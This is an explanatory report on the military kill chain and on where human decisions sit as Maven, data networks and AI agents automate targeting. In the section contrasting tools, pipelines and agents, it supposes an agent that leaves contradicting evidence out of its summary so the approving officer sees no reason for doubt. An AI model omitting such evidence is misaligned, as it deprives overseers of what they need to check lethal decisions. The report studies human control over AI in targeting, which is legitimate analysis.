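# Where human decision points sit in automated kill chains

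## The targeting cycle and the human decisions in it

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which a military detects a target, strikes it and checks the result. The US armed forces divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). People have long done this work using sensors, maps, radios and databases. Militaries are now handing some of the steps between detection and strike to software, including AI agents, which are language-model programs that plan their own sub-tasks and decide when to ask a person. Governments generally promise that a person will still approve the strike. The value of that approval depends on what that person can know, and most of what they know comes from judgments other people made earlier, sometimes months before.

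Those earlier judgments are easiest to see when people run the chain by hand. The main public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the US doctrine (official guidance on how forces should operate) for choosing and striking targets. Commanders must follow it unless they judge the circumstances exceptional. The 2018 edition is public, and no later edition appears to be. However, the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), which governs a ten-day course for targeting staff, lists the publication without a date and still teaches the same cycle and the same six steps. More detailed rules are harder to see because ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the services' shared manual for fast-moving targets, has restricted distribution. Public doctrine therefore shows who is supposed to decide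 what, but gives much less detail about time limits and thresholds.

### The six phases, and F2T2EA inside the fifth

F2T2EA is part of a slower process, the joint targeting cycle. "Joint" means that land, sea, air and other forces work under one joint force commander. Each force is a "component" with its own commander.

In phase 1 the joint force commander sets objectives and issues targeting guidance. The guidance covers priorities, the criteria for identifying targets, the actions forces may take against them, and whether anyone may validate targets or approve target lists on the commander's behalf.

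Phase 2 is target development. Analysts take an enemy system such as an air-defence network, break it into components (radars, missile sites, airfields) and work down to individual targets and the parts of each that matter. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) reports that analysing a single target system can take many months and ought to begin in peacetime. NATO members learned in the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State that a force can easily run out of prepared targets within days or weeks.

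In phase 3 the staff match weapons, or non-lethal means, to the vulnerable parts of each target and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. In phase 4 the commander approves, rejects or amends a ranked list of targets, and the components receive their orders. Units plan and carry out the missions in phase 5. Phase 6, combat assessment, is a check on whether the strikes achieved anything, and its results feed back into the objectives. Staffs often work on several phases at once.

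A target moves through a series of lists. Someone nominates an entity, and analysts open an electronic folder on it. When the folder meets a set standard, the entity goes onto a candidate list. After validation it moves to the joint target list, or to the restricted target list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Components pick the targets they want struck in a given period from those two lists, and the staff merge the picks into the joint integrated prioritised target list, which the commander approves in phase 4. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, embassies and other places protected by international law or the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may use weapons).

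F2T2EA belongs to phase 5:

- *Find*: a sensor picks something up, and people decide whether it deserves a closer look.
- *Fix*: analysts and sensor operators establish what it is and exactly where.
- *Track*: they keep it in view. If they lose it, they usually have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.
- *Target*: staff check the restrictions, work out the options and obtain a decision to strike.
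- *Engage*: the order goes out and the weapon is released.
- *Assess*: someone takes a first look at the damage.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe find, fix, track and assess as heavy on surveillance, and target and engage as heavy on decision-making. That is probably accurate about where staff hours go, but it understates the importance of human judgment in the early steps, because a misidentification there carries through every later step that relies on it.

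### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to plan for. Some have a fixed strike time. For others, called "on-call" targets, planners prepare the action and wait for the target to appear. Dynamic targeting covers targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24-hour period. These are either known targets that nobody had selected for this cycle or targets that nobody expected to find.

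The same general standards of diligence apply to deliberate and dynamic targeting, but a dynamic target may be struck with less detail in its folder. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for striking it. Someone has to judge how much is enough, and in dynamic targeting they have little time to do it.

Planned and unexpected targets both go through the find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA) steps. In a deliberate strike on a planned target, the people carrying out these steps mostly confirm earlier decisions, though they occasionally change or cancel them. In a dynamic strike on an unexpected target, they have to build almost the entire case for the strike during these steps.

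Real operations mix the two. The Joint Chiefs give an example from the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. Before the night of the strike, a task force had already prioritised a target, studied its pattern of behaviour and broadcast warnings to civilians to stay out of the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Imagery analysts checked the surroundings for likely collateral damage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance. The attack killed eight people whom the task force counted as enemy.

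Pressure for speed had begun to change who made targeting decisions, and when, well before AI arrived. For a "time-sensitive" target, one so dangerous or fleeting that it needs an immediate response, only the joint force commander may validate the target, and the commander accepts a higher risk in doing so. The publication advises doing as much of the coordinating and deciding as possible beforehand, and pushing authority down to whichever command post has the best view of the situation. A single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete all six steps, with a much shorter approval process. Humans still make the decisions in such a strike, but they make some of them in advance, in general terms, about a type of target.

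### Decision points, approvals and integrating judgments

The word "decision" has several meanings in this process. A *decision point* is any place in the chain where a person can change or stop what happens next. An *approval* is a formal, recorded decision point at which a named authority says yes or no. An *integrating judgment* combines the results of several steps to settle a question that no single result is enough to settle, such as whether this is still the right target.

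In a hypothetical case, analysts conclude in March that an enemy brigade stores rockets in a warehouse. A board checks the file against the commander's guidance and the law of war, then adds the warehouse to the target list. In June the commander approves a week's worth of targets, including the warehouse. The board's decision and the commander's decision are both approvals, each made on a specific date by a specific authority.

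On the morning of the strike, an officer sees in the overnight imagery that the guards have gone and that vans with a food company's markings stand in the yard. The officer remembers a report that the brigade moved north ten days ago. The file describes the warehouse as it was in March. Somebody has to put these three pieces of information together to judge whether there are still rockets in the building, and doing so is the integrating judgment. It takes place at a decision point only if the officer has a way to halt the strike.

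Suppose the officer thinks it over and concludes, on good grounds, that the rockets are still there. The strike goes ahead, and the file looks the same as if nobody had opened the imagery. An integrating judgment can therefore drop out of the process while the paperwork stays complete, whereas removing an approval leaves a missing signature.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually describes human control with three phrases. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot strike a target until that person approves it. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while that person watches and can override it. People are *out of the loop* if the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself and nobody can intervene once it is active.

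US policy counts weapons with a person on the loop as autonomous. The Pentagon's directive, quoted by Heller (2023) in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, defines autonomous weapons to include operator-supervised weapons that can select and engage targets "without further operator input after activation". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that definitions of this kind cover the close-in guns that most navies have used against incoming missiles for decades. Ekelhof lists the American Phalanx gun, the Patriot battery and Israel's Iron Dome as systems that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess on their own, but she sets them aside because defence against a missile already in flight leaves little planning time and involves no elaborate targeting process.

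All three labels describe the relation between a weapon and its operator from activation onwards, which covers the engage step and a little either side of it. They are useful for sorting weapons, but they don't show who put the target on the list, when, or on what evidence. An officer who has studied a target for a month and one who receives only a set of coordinates are both "in the loop" if each has to press the button. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law goes further and calls the loop an unhelpful construct. It locates human control in the wider set of systems, processes and doctrines that people build to manage the conduct of war.

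### Twelve decisions, in order

The table follows one target from the commander's guidance to the damage report. The last column is an interpretation of the doctrine, which does not sort its decisions this way. "Staff finding" means that someone records a conclusion that does not itself authorise or forbid the strike.

| Decision | Who decides | On what evidence | Can they stop the chain? | Record | Kind |
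| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Commander's guidance | Joint force commander, within national direction | Mission analysis, threat assessments | Yes, for whole classes of target | Plans and orders | Approval |
| 2. Nomination | Components, agencies, commander's staff | Analysis of the enemy system, target folder | Yes, by leaving the entity out | Nomination list, folder | Staff finding |
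| 3. Vetting (optional) | Intelligence agencies, if the commander asks | Intelligence on what the target is and does | No, they advise | The agencies' response | Staff finding |
| 4. Validation | A validation board or similar body, for the commander | Folder, guidance, law of war, rules of engagement | Yes | Entry on the joint or restricted target list | Approval |
| 5. Weapon choice | Weapons specialists, component commander | The target's weak points, models of weapon effects | Only by finding no workable option | Worksheets in the target file | Staff finding |
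| 6. Collateral damage estimate | Trained and certified staff | A standard method applied to weapon and surroundings | No, but a high estimate can send the decision upwards | Estimate in the target file | Staff finding |
| 7. Approval of the prioritised list | Joint force commander or a delegate | Draft list, staff briefing | Yes | The approved list | Approval |
| 8. Detection | Sensor operators, analysts | Sensor data, earlier intelligence | Yes, by discarding it | An entry if it goes forward | Integrating judgment |
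| 9. Positive identification | Analysts, sensor operators or aircrew | Visual recognition, electronic signatures, friend-or-foe systems | Yes | The result, without the reasoning | Integrating judgment |
| 10. Choice of option | Operations staff recommend, the holder of engagement authority decides | Location, time left, restrictions, estimates, available weapons | Yes | The decision to engage | Approval |
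| 11. Strike order | The engaging component, then the crew | The approved option and a last check of identity | Yes, until release | The order as sent | Approval, with an unrecorded judgment that nothing has changed |
| 12. Assessment | Crew first, analysts later | Crew reports, sensor images | Not this strike, only a repeat | Damage reports | Staff finding |

A decision is marked "unrecorded" when the publication's account of the cycle mentions no record of the reasoning behind it. An investigator may well be able to reconstruct some of that reasoning from aircraft video and staff chat logs, but nobody has to write down why they judged a shape on a screen to be a missile launcher.

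Most of the documentation is produced during planning, in decisions 1 to 7, and staff condense it for more senior commanders. Component staff reduce the folder on a target, which may be large, to a target brief, summarize the weapons analysis in worksheets, and brief the component commander on the whole plan. The joint force commander normally hears a summary of that plan, so the person with the most power to refuse sees the most condensed version of the evidence. No commander could read every folder, so approving the list is largely a decision to trust the people below. The publication also mildly discourages removing targets, telling commanders to bear in mind that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire list ineffective.

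Under the publication, the decision to authorise a strike or send it to a higher level may not rest solely on a mechanical process or a casualty estimate. If the expected harm exceeds the regional command's criteria, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimate in decision 6 is therefore an input for the commander, who must still weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

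Correcting the file is also a decision, and only some people can make it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the joint force is mainly responsible for target development, but much of the underlying intelligence is in a shared national database. Only accounts with the right code can create, change or delete records in the database's controlled part. Other producers can submit a change request and wait for the responsible organisation to review it. An analyst who notices that a building has changed use may therefore be unable to update the central record that day. The 2016 edition is out of date, and the Joint Targeting School now lists one two revisions later.

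In the execution half of the cycle, staff have less evidence and make decisions faster. They may match a new detection to a planned target, take it forward for dynamic targeting, pass it to the deliberate process, keep looking, or drop it, perhaps with an entry on the no-strike list. Positive identification comes in the fix step. A related check, combat identification, must characterise the object accurately enough to support a decision to fire, and it continues through the engagement in case something changes.

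Operations staff validate the target again at the start of the target step. They check it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and make sure that no other restriction applies. The procedure therefore calls for a planned target to be validated at least twice, once by a board and once by people who have a weapon in range and limited time to use it.

The table omits the most important integrating judgment in the cycle because no one is assigned to make it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it critical, during execution, to analyse whether planned targets still contribute to the objectives and whether their locations are accurate. This is the warehouse officer's question. The passage does not specify which post should do this analysis or what form it should take. The intelligence cell, the operations floor or the crew may do it, or each may assume that another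 has.

### Vetting is optional, and time makes old answers worse

Vetting and validation are separate checks. In vetting, intelligence agencies check that the target is what the file describes. In validation, a board checks that a target of that description fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validation does not test the description, so a board can apply the rules correctly and still validate a bakery that the file lists as a rocket store.

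The Joint Chiefs make vetting optional. The commander starts it for targets that are at high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have a civilian as well as a military use. The Joint Chiefs say that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave too little analysis for the targets that need it most. The agencies' answer clarifies the uncertainty about a target, but it does not limit the commander's authority to strike or shift any of the risk onto the agencies.

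In Ekelhof's stricter account of the NATO process, staff need to vet all targets before nominating them, and failing to do so could lead to mistaken engagements and violations of the law of war. Validation in her account also covers more than the American version, including whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate and credible, whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would follow from leaving it alone.

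The American argument about scarce analysts is serious, but it relies on the commander to recognise which targets carry a high risk of mischaracterisation, and the most dangerous errors are in files that look routine. An unvetted target still goes through the command's own quality control, since its folder has to meet the command's standards before the entity becomes a candidate, but nobody outside the command gives a second opinion. The publication also describes validation as something that happens to "vetted" candidates, although its own rule makes vetting optional.

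Before deciding to engage, the commander should consider the concerns of the intelligence agencies, and the agencies should have a chance to raise them again at the targeting board or a similar meeting, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. This is the closest thing in the cycle to an expiry date, but it is only a recommendation and sets no number of days. The only concern named is intelligence gain or loss, meaning what a command would stop learning if it destroyed, say, a radio site it was listening to. That does not cover whether the site is still a radio site. Because the agencies first raise their concerns during vetting, a target that skipped vetting may reach the board with no recorded concerns to revisit.

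### Control was already spread out

Ekelhof's research is useful because it draws on the people who carry out targeting, whereas doctrine describes how it should be done. She interviewed and talked with more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, planners, weapons specialists, legal advisers and commanders, and took part in targeting courses, exercises and wargames. She found that people exercise control over force throughout the targeting process, not only at weapon release. They choose what to attack over several phases, often before anyone has thought about a weapon. One Pentagon intelligence specialist told her that 85 to 90 percent of targeting is intelligence work.

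Her clearest example is an airstrike that involves no AI. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), she follows an F-16 pilot sent to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, a collateral damage estimate, recommended weapons, an aim point and the weather forecast.

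The find step of F2T2EA then consists of flying to coordinates already in the system. At the fix step, where identification should happen, the pilot typically does not see the compound and relies on the aircraft's systems and on validation done at headquarters. Tracking is trivial because the target is a stationary building. The target step requires no active legal deliberation in the cockpit, and if the risk of collateral damage is low, the pilot may not need to ask for permission in flight. At the engage step, the bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch. Assessment may amount to confirming where the bomb hit. The pilot does not gather intelligence on the target or analyse the law at any step.

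The pilot is literally in the loop here, but may not be in control. The campaign group Article 36, which Ekelhof quotes, holds that pressing a fire button in response to a computer's indications, without clarity or awareness, is not human control in any substantive sense. One can reply that the pilot knows the target from the briefing and anticipates a particular effect. Ekelhof thinks the pilot's control may be the wrong thing to ask about. She would ask whether the military organisation as a whole keeps control over the critical decisions, an arrangement she calls distributed control.

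Her evidence shows where people exercise control, but much less about how well they do so. Her interviewees are anonymous, and two Dutch ministries commissioned the research, one of which cleared the article for release. She concentrates on deliberate targeting and does not address the particular problems that autonomous technology raises in dynamic targeting. *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has also replaced the NATO doctrine she worked from. Still, her description closely matches the American publication. She also points to operational data on US drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Analysts concluded from these data that reducing civilian casualties depends on the entire engagement process, including planning and training, and not only on the aircraft.

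*NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda 2015) had used the same cycle to support a quite different conclusion, arguing that weapons which perform targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, provided that people make the critical decisions about when and how to use them. On that view, enough human control earlier in the cycle can make up for its absence at the end. The argument depends largely on whether people actually exercise that earlier control. If software has since taken over the analysis and the matching of weapons to targets, those steps can no longer supply the human judgment missing from a weapon with nobody in the loop.

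Ekelhof points out that a decision at one stage limits what people at later stages can decide. In the F-16 flight, the pilot's identification of the compound depends on validation at headquarters, which depends on the folder, and the American rules make an outside check of the folder optional. If the compound had changed hands since the analysts opened its file, several people could have stopped the strike, but each would have had a reason to think someone else had already checked.

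## What networks and AI agents automate, and where the time is saved

When people run a kill chain by hand, they spend much of the time moving information. An analyst finds a launcher on one screen, someone retypes its coordinates into another system, and an operations officer asks by radio which battery can reach it. Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to remove these delays through Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the idea that any sensor should be able to pass a target to any weapon, whichever service owns them. Officials later added "Combined" to the name, making it CJADC2, to signal that US forces fight alongside allies (Demarest, 2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*).

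The concept divides command into three activities: sense, make sense and act. Sensing means collecting data from satellites, aircraft, ships and troops. Making sense means merging and interpreting the data, and acting means choosing a response and sending the order. Most integrating judgments, such as whether a warehouse still holds rockets, fall under "make sense". Officials use the term faster command and control both for speeding up the flow of data into and out of that activity while leaving the judgment to people, and for automating the judgment too.

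CJADC2 is a goal that many programmes serve, and in 2026 it is only partly built. The Pentagon declared a "minimum viable" version in February 2024 (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). A year later, Congress's auditors found that the department still had no framework to guide the effort and was not tracking progress toward concrete goals (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon seeks over $2 billion to move beyond "fragmented" deployments and put command software on a single display (DefenseScoop, 2026, *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*). More than $1.5 billion of that would widen access to one product, the Maven Smart System (FedScoop, *DOD looks to move beyond ‘fragmented’ CJADC2 deployments with $2B budget request*).

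### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrow job of searching drone video for people and vehicles. Google worked on it until 2018, when the company withdrew after employees protested. The data company Palantir then took over as the main industry partner. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the first use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected.

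The Maven Smart System grew out of that project and does far more. It can combine drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or launchers that could hit it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result on a video feed.

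One program supports work from the find step to the assess step. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Approvals remain as stages in a digital workflow. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the Army version, in which a strike request goes from intelligence analysts to decision-makers, then to firing units, and then back to analysts who examine the damage.

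CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because the interface lets people validate the labels that software puts on images. But CSIS gives no error rates from before and after Maven to show whether people check those labels well.

### The language model inside it

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects language models to the data in Maven. In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic announced that the platform would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and Claude became the first language model in Maven. Palantir's documents list tools for analysing uploaded files, building interactive assistants and writing functions that run on a language model. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that these models can process thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. He also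 said they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on to Maven, whose data fusion and damage assessment are older than any large language model. In this account, Claude coordinated other modules for the operator but did not directly recommend targets. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) says commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The system could then review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

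Both accounts could be right. Older software may hold the candidate targets while a language model turns an officer's request into a ranked list of them. If so, calling the model an "interface" understates its role, because ranking involves a judgment about which targets matter, and a person may never look at a target near the bottom of a long list.

The Pentagon has since dropped Claude. Anthropic refused to give up contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work off Anthropic. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of BBC reporting, says that use had stopped by early October, about two months late because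 Claude was part of so many systems. Maven's user base kept growing, which supports Defense One's view that the language model is a replaceable part.

### Iran, and the allies

The war with Iran, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which it says is ten times what was possible before Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley, a Pentagon official, gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days at a conference, which works out at about 340 a day. Another Pentagon official said at the conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September.

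These figures show the scale of the campaign better than Maven's contribution to it, because they do not separate targets that Maven's models found from targets that analysts had put on file long before and Maven only displayed. Many were probably already on file, since these were the first days of a planned war. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed. Accounts conflict on Maven's role in the strike on a girls' school at Minab.

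Britain is pursuing the same idea with a "digital targeting web", due in 2027. In June 2025 its government promised more than £1 billion for the web, in which a sensor on a ship or in space could cue a fighter, a drone or a cyber operation. Britain announced the whole web and set a date for it at the outset, whereas Maven was an intelligence tool that an Army corps adapted for its artillery before it spread to every US combatant command.

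Other NATO allies use Maven itself. The software can restrict what each user sees by role and clearance, which helped NATO members join an American exercise in 2023. But these restrictions could also mean that an allied officer who has to agree to a strike sees less of the evidence than the American who proposed it.

### A tool, a pipeline and an agent

"Automation" can mean three quite different arrangements, depending on who or what chooses the next step.

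A *single-step tool* does one task and gives the result to a person, who decides what to do next. Maven worked this way in its early years, when it marked objects in video. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, matches other methods to other steps, such as anomaly detection for finding targets and clustering for estimating battle damage. The article argues that doctrine must specify where a person has to intervene.

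A *fixed pipeline* runs several steps in an order that engineers set in advance. For example, a detection might produce coordinates that fill in a strike request, which then goes to an officer. Davidovic (2026) points out in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that programmers must anticipate what such a system will look for. It can raise an alert when something crosses a perimeter, but a commander cannot tell it mid-operation to start looking for a hostage. When its sensors disagree, it will probably just display the reading with the highest confidence.

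An *agent* chooses the steps itself. It receives a goal in plain language, breaks it into sub-tasks, uses databases and sensors, examines the results, and repeats until it judges the goal met. In one of Davidovic's examples, radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a video tracker shows 38. An agent could work out from the delays and viewing angles that both sensors are following the same vehicle, whereas a pipeline would need a rule written for that pair of sensors. An agent can also send another sensor to look, or decide that it has enough evidence, without consulting a person.

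An approving officer can learn once, from a pipeline's design, which checks it runs. An agent may run different checks on each target, so the officer has to find out what it did each time. In the warehouse case, an agent could open the overnight imagery for every building on the list, which most staffs don't have time to do. It could also conclude that the food vans were supplying the brigade and leave them out of its summary, and the approving officer would then see no reason for doubt in the file.

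Davidovic concludes that agents used for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations make human judgment ineffective in the parts of the chain they handle. She describes an architecture she expects militaries to adopt, and grants that it is unclear how far they have done so. Her argument is strongest where an agent settles conflicts in the evidence before anyone sees them, and weaker where the agent has to show those conflicts to a person with time to look into them.

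### What the US strategy says, and what is in use

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued a six-page AI strategy memo. One of its seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The public text does not define "kill chain execution", which could mean drafting a strike order for an officer to sign or running most of the steps that lead up to the signature.

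The memo is much more specific about speed. Project leaders must report monthly, focusing on deployment speed and operational cycle time. The department wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and a new board can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". It calls for measures of "mission impact", which could include wrongly identified targets, but the public text does not say so. Some of the strategy is in classified annexes.

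The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, is more carefully worded. According to the announcement, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. Even if this is true, the agents still determine which events become options. A commander who picks the best of three options makes a real choice, but without considering the possibilities the agents left out.

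Maven's computer vision and data fusion are certainly used in war, and its language-model tools were used during the Iran war, according to several news reports. Agent Network has partners in the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America, but the announcement does not describe an agent running any part of an actual strike. In examples Palantir published in March 2026, agents analyse detections from drone sensors and generate recommendations. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its core. Agents are therefore close to the kill chain and may be part of it, but the public record does not show one choosing the steps in a real strike.

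### Two ways to shorten a chain

The usual measure of progress is sensor-to-shooter time, which runs from a sensor's detection to a weapon's release. It combines time that people spend thinking with time that they spend waiting. The chain in this table is an invented example, with times in minutes:

| Version of the chain | Waiting and data transfer | Deliberation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
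| Run by hand | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Faster transfer only | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Five-minute chain | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Automating the transfer saves 88 minutes and leaves people the same 30 minutes to deliberate, for a total of 32 minutes. Because the transfer now takes only two minutes, cutting the total to five means taking 27 minutes from deliberation, which leaves three.

If deliberation time stays the same, faster transfer can speed up the chain by at most the original total divided by the deliberation time. In this example, that is 120 minutes divided by 30, or four times. The five-minute chain is 24 times as fast, so deliberation must also take less time. People can ask fewer questions or spend less time on each, and more people can work at once. Commanders can settle some questions in advance, as they do for on-call targets. Software can also answer some of the questions, in which case a log may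 record what used to be a human judgment as a few seconds of processing.

Waiting can also be useful. A staff that spreads 30 minutes of deliberation over two hours sees more of the target than one that deliberates for 30 minutes straight, because in the other 90 minutes a drone may pass over again or a family may come out of the building. But a long delay between identification and strike also gives civilians more time to arrive unnoticed, so a faster chain can be safer if someone checks the target again just before the strike.

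### What the published figures show

Some reports describe time saved in transferring target data. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. General John Cogbill of the corps said the series began as a way to identify possible targets with AI and pass them digitally to a firing unit (MeriTalk, 2024). In a more recent Scarlet Dragon exercise, a rocket-launcher unit practiced loading onto and deploying from a transport aircraft while receiving target data through Maven, according to the Department of War.

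Saving time on data transfer can leave people with less information. In the 2021 exercise, satellites sent estimates of a target's location in a compact, machine-readable form instead of detailed pictures for people to look at. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (2022), which takes this detail from *The Economist*, describes the change as a further move away from meaningful human control. Whether it was depends on whether an analyst could still call up the pictures. If not, the change saved time by removing something a person could have checked.

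Most of the published numbers do not reveal which kind of saving they measure:

| Figure | Source and conditions | Kind of saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes cut to 20 seconds | Army officials on Project Convergence, a 2020 exercise in Arizona | Not revealed |
| About 20 people match a cell of over 2,000 | Probasco, on Scarlet Dragon, from interviews in 2023 and 2024 | Staff; effect on deliberation not revealed |
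| 1,000 targeting decisions an hour | Probasco, on a goal of Army leaders | None yet, since this is an ambition |
| Tenfold speed from computer vision, and a further fivefold from language models | Anonymous official in Manson's book, in CSIS | Not revealed |
| 97 percent of time gathering data, 3 percent analysing it | Project Maven's founding director, 2026, in CSIS | Gathering and transfer |
| "Hours to seconds" | Palantir's chief executive, 2026, in Al-Monitor | Not revealed |

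The exercise results date from before 2025 and describe older software. They also come from training, where there is less to deliberate about; Scarlet Dragon, for instance, ends with units firing at practice targets. The 2,000-person cell in the comparison worked in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco reports that the 20-person cell could match its performance, but does not give a time for either cell or say how many hard cases each faced.

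If a kill chain falls from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, either people were deliberating for less than 20 seconds to begin with and nearly all of the original time was transfer, or the exercise cut deliberation too. If the tenfold and fivefold gains multiply, they make a chain 50 times as fast, which would cut 120 minutes to less than two and a half. But the official may have meant that a staff handles 50 times as many targets, which it can do by working on many at once while each still takes an hour. The count of targets struck in Iran could likewise reflect faster work on each target or more targets handled at once.

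The best evidence that speed can be harmless is a rough estimate by Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, that analysts spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If he is right, a two-hour chain contains under four minutes of analysis, all of which could fit in a five-minute chain. Staff could even use some of the hours they save to think longer about each target. But Cukor was describing analysts' work in general, and even by his estimate, speeding up a chain more than about 33 times would cut into the time for analysis. Some of the 97 percent was probably judgment too, since people who gather reports by hand may notice that two of them disagree.

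Whether staff keep the time they save depends on what their commanders ask for. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people working without a break would have 72 seconds for each decision. *The Decision Advantage*, an opinion article by Gizzi, McDonnell and Garcia, who have worked for the Navy's command-and-control programme office, calls for "minimizing the number of human-in-the-loop decision command nodes" as operations speed up. That would shorten the chain by removing points where a person could stop it.

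Software that drafts options can also add to the work of judging them. In a U.S. Air Force experiment, only some of the machine-generated courses of action were viable, so someone had to check them. In a monthly report on cycle time, the time spent checking looks the same as time spent waiting for a file.

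## Find, fix and track: deciding what the evidence shows

Before anyone can propose a strike, someone has to conclude that there is an object at a certain place, that it is a rocket launcher and not a lorry full of pipes, and that it is still the object a drone filmed an hour ago. The find, fix and track steps produce these conclusions. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023) splits the six steps of the kill chain into 28 functions to match an AI method to each. Fifteen of the 28 belong to find, fix and track. The methods that scored best were simple statistical ones such as clustering and linear regression, partly because a user can follow how they reach a result. In practice, however, Maven's computer vision and the language models attached to it are neural networks, which are much harder to follow.

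### What analysts decide

Suppose a staff is hunting a mobile rocket launcher. At 09:10 a radar aircraft detects a heavy vehicle leaving a wood. At 09:25 a drone films a truck with a long covered load on a road 12 kilometres away. A few minutes later, a man on an intercepted call mentions moving "the long one".

An operator or analyst decides where a drone goes next, within the priorities commanders set among sensors. If the drone follows a truck away from a wood, nobody is watching the wood, and a launcher may still be there. This choice determines which facts can reach the target file, although it hardly looks like a decision about a target because it produces no statement about one.

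Then the staff must decide whether the radar and the drone saw the same vehicle. Twelve kilometres in 15 minutes is 48 kilometres an hour, which a loaded truck can manage, so the reports could equally describe one vehicle or two. If they describe one, the covered load looks suspicious because it came out of a wood where launchers might hide; otherwise, the film just shows a truck on a road. Combining reports from several sensors into one description of an object is called data fusion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff place it in the fix step, where it is supposed to confirm, identify and locate the target.

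The next step is positive identification, which means determining what the object is. The methods accepted under American doctrine, from visual recognition to electronic signatures, establish what an object looks like or emits. They are much less reliable for establishing what people are using it for, so analysts can identify a warehouse correctly and still be wrong about what is inside.

Allies have also disagreed about when identification must happen. In a reservation to a targeting doctrine that has since been replaced (NATO, 2016), Italy maintained that forces must always obtain positive identification during execution in dynamic targeting, but not necessarily in other targeting. On that reading, nobody had to identify the compound in Ekelhof's F-16 example again on the night of the attack.

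The truck now passes behind a hill, and six minutes later a truck comes out on the other side. It may not be the same one, but nobody will repeat the fix step unless somebody admits to having lost the track. Even if it is the same truck, the crew could have unloaded it or picked up passengers while it was out of sight.

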